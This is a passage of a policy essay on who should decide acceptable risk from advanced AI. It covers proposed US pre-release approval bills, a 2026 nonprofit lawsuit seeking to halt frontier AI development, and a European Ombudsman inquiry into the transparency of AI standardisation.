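Some American legislators want the government to decide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in Transformer in December 2026. It is one of three major proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December. Other bills would leave the decision to developers and make them pay for the damage, but wouldn't give anyone else a chance to refuse the risk.

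The most serious problem that Hermansson and Hansson's questions reveal in the developer's case is that the people who decide also profit. An approval rule would separate these roles, and American voters could remove a government that accepted too much risk. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and a catastrophe would affect everybody else too. Approval before release would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the developer.

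On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

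The philosophical dispute about a right against risk has a counterpart in California's unfair competition law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property, so being at risk isn't enough. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation's staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as a loss. The nonprofits may therefore be able to bring a claim that most of the people they worry about could not.

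A judge might still hesitate to grant what the plaintiffs ask. The companies' leaders have given them good evidence that the risk is real, but stopping development would also affect patients who might have benefited from new medicines, and those patients aren't represented in the case either. Public Citizen has no more of a mandate from the world's population than Anthropic does. Public Citizen could answer that it doesn't need a mandate to object to a risk, because the people who want to impose the risk should have to justify it.

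In Europe, the dispute has been about the committee that writes the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was secretive and that large technology companies dominated it. The group wanted consultants to disclose their clients, in addition to the minutes and affiliations it had already requested.

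The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, "market driven" activity. Seven of its officials observe the committee, but they don't draft the standards. The Commission can't interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law, but it can refuse to approve the finished standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission also said it couldn't release the experts' affiliations because it didn't have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another.

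As evidence that industry doesn't dominate, the Commission cited a 2025 survey in which more than half of respondents were from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent experts. But ETUC reports that only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. If all the others worked for industry, the non-industry share of eligible participants could be as low as 38%. The Commission also said industry's central role was reasonable, because standards need technical expertise and companies are their main users. Like Ho-Dac's argument, this is more convincing for choosing methods than for setting acceptable levels of harm, since the people harmed don't use the standard.

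In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on whether it could require more openness. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, but it hadn't considered minutes or lists of participants. The Commission maintained that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law and that publishing them would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests.

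Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage these bodies to be more open, but the Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding.

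The Commission's review may matter more than the minutes, because one criterion on its checklist is that a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". If the final risk standard still lets providers set acceptable risk levels, the Commission will have to decide whether a company's own criteria meet that test.
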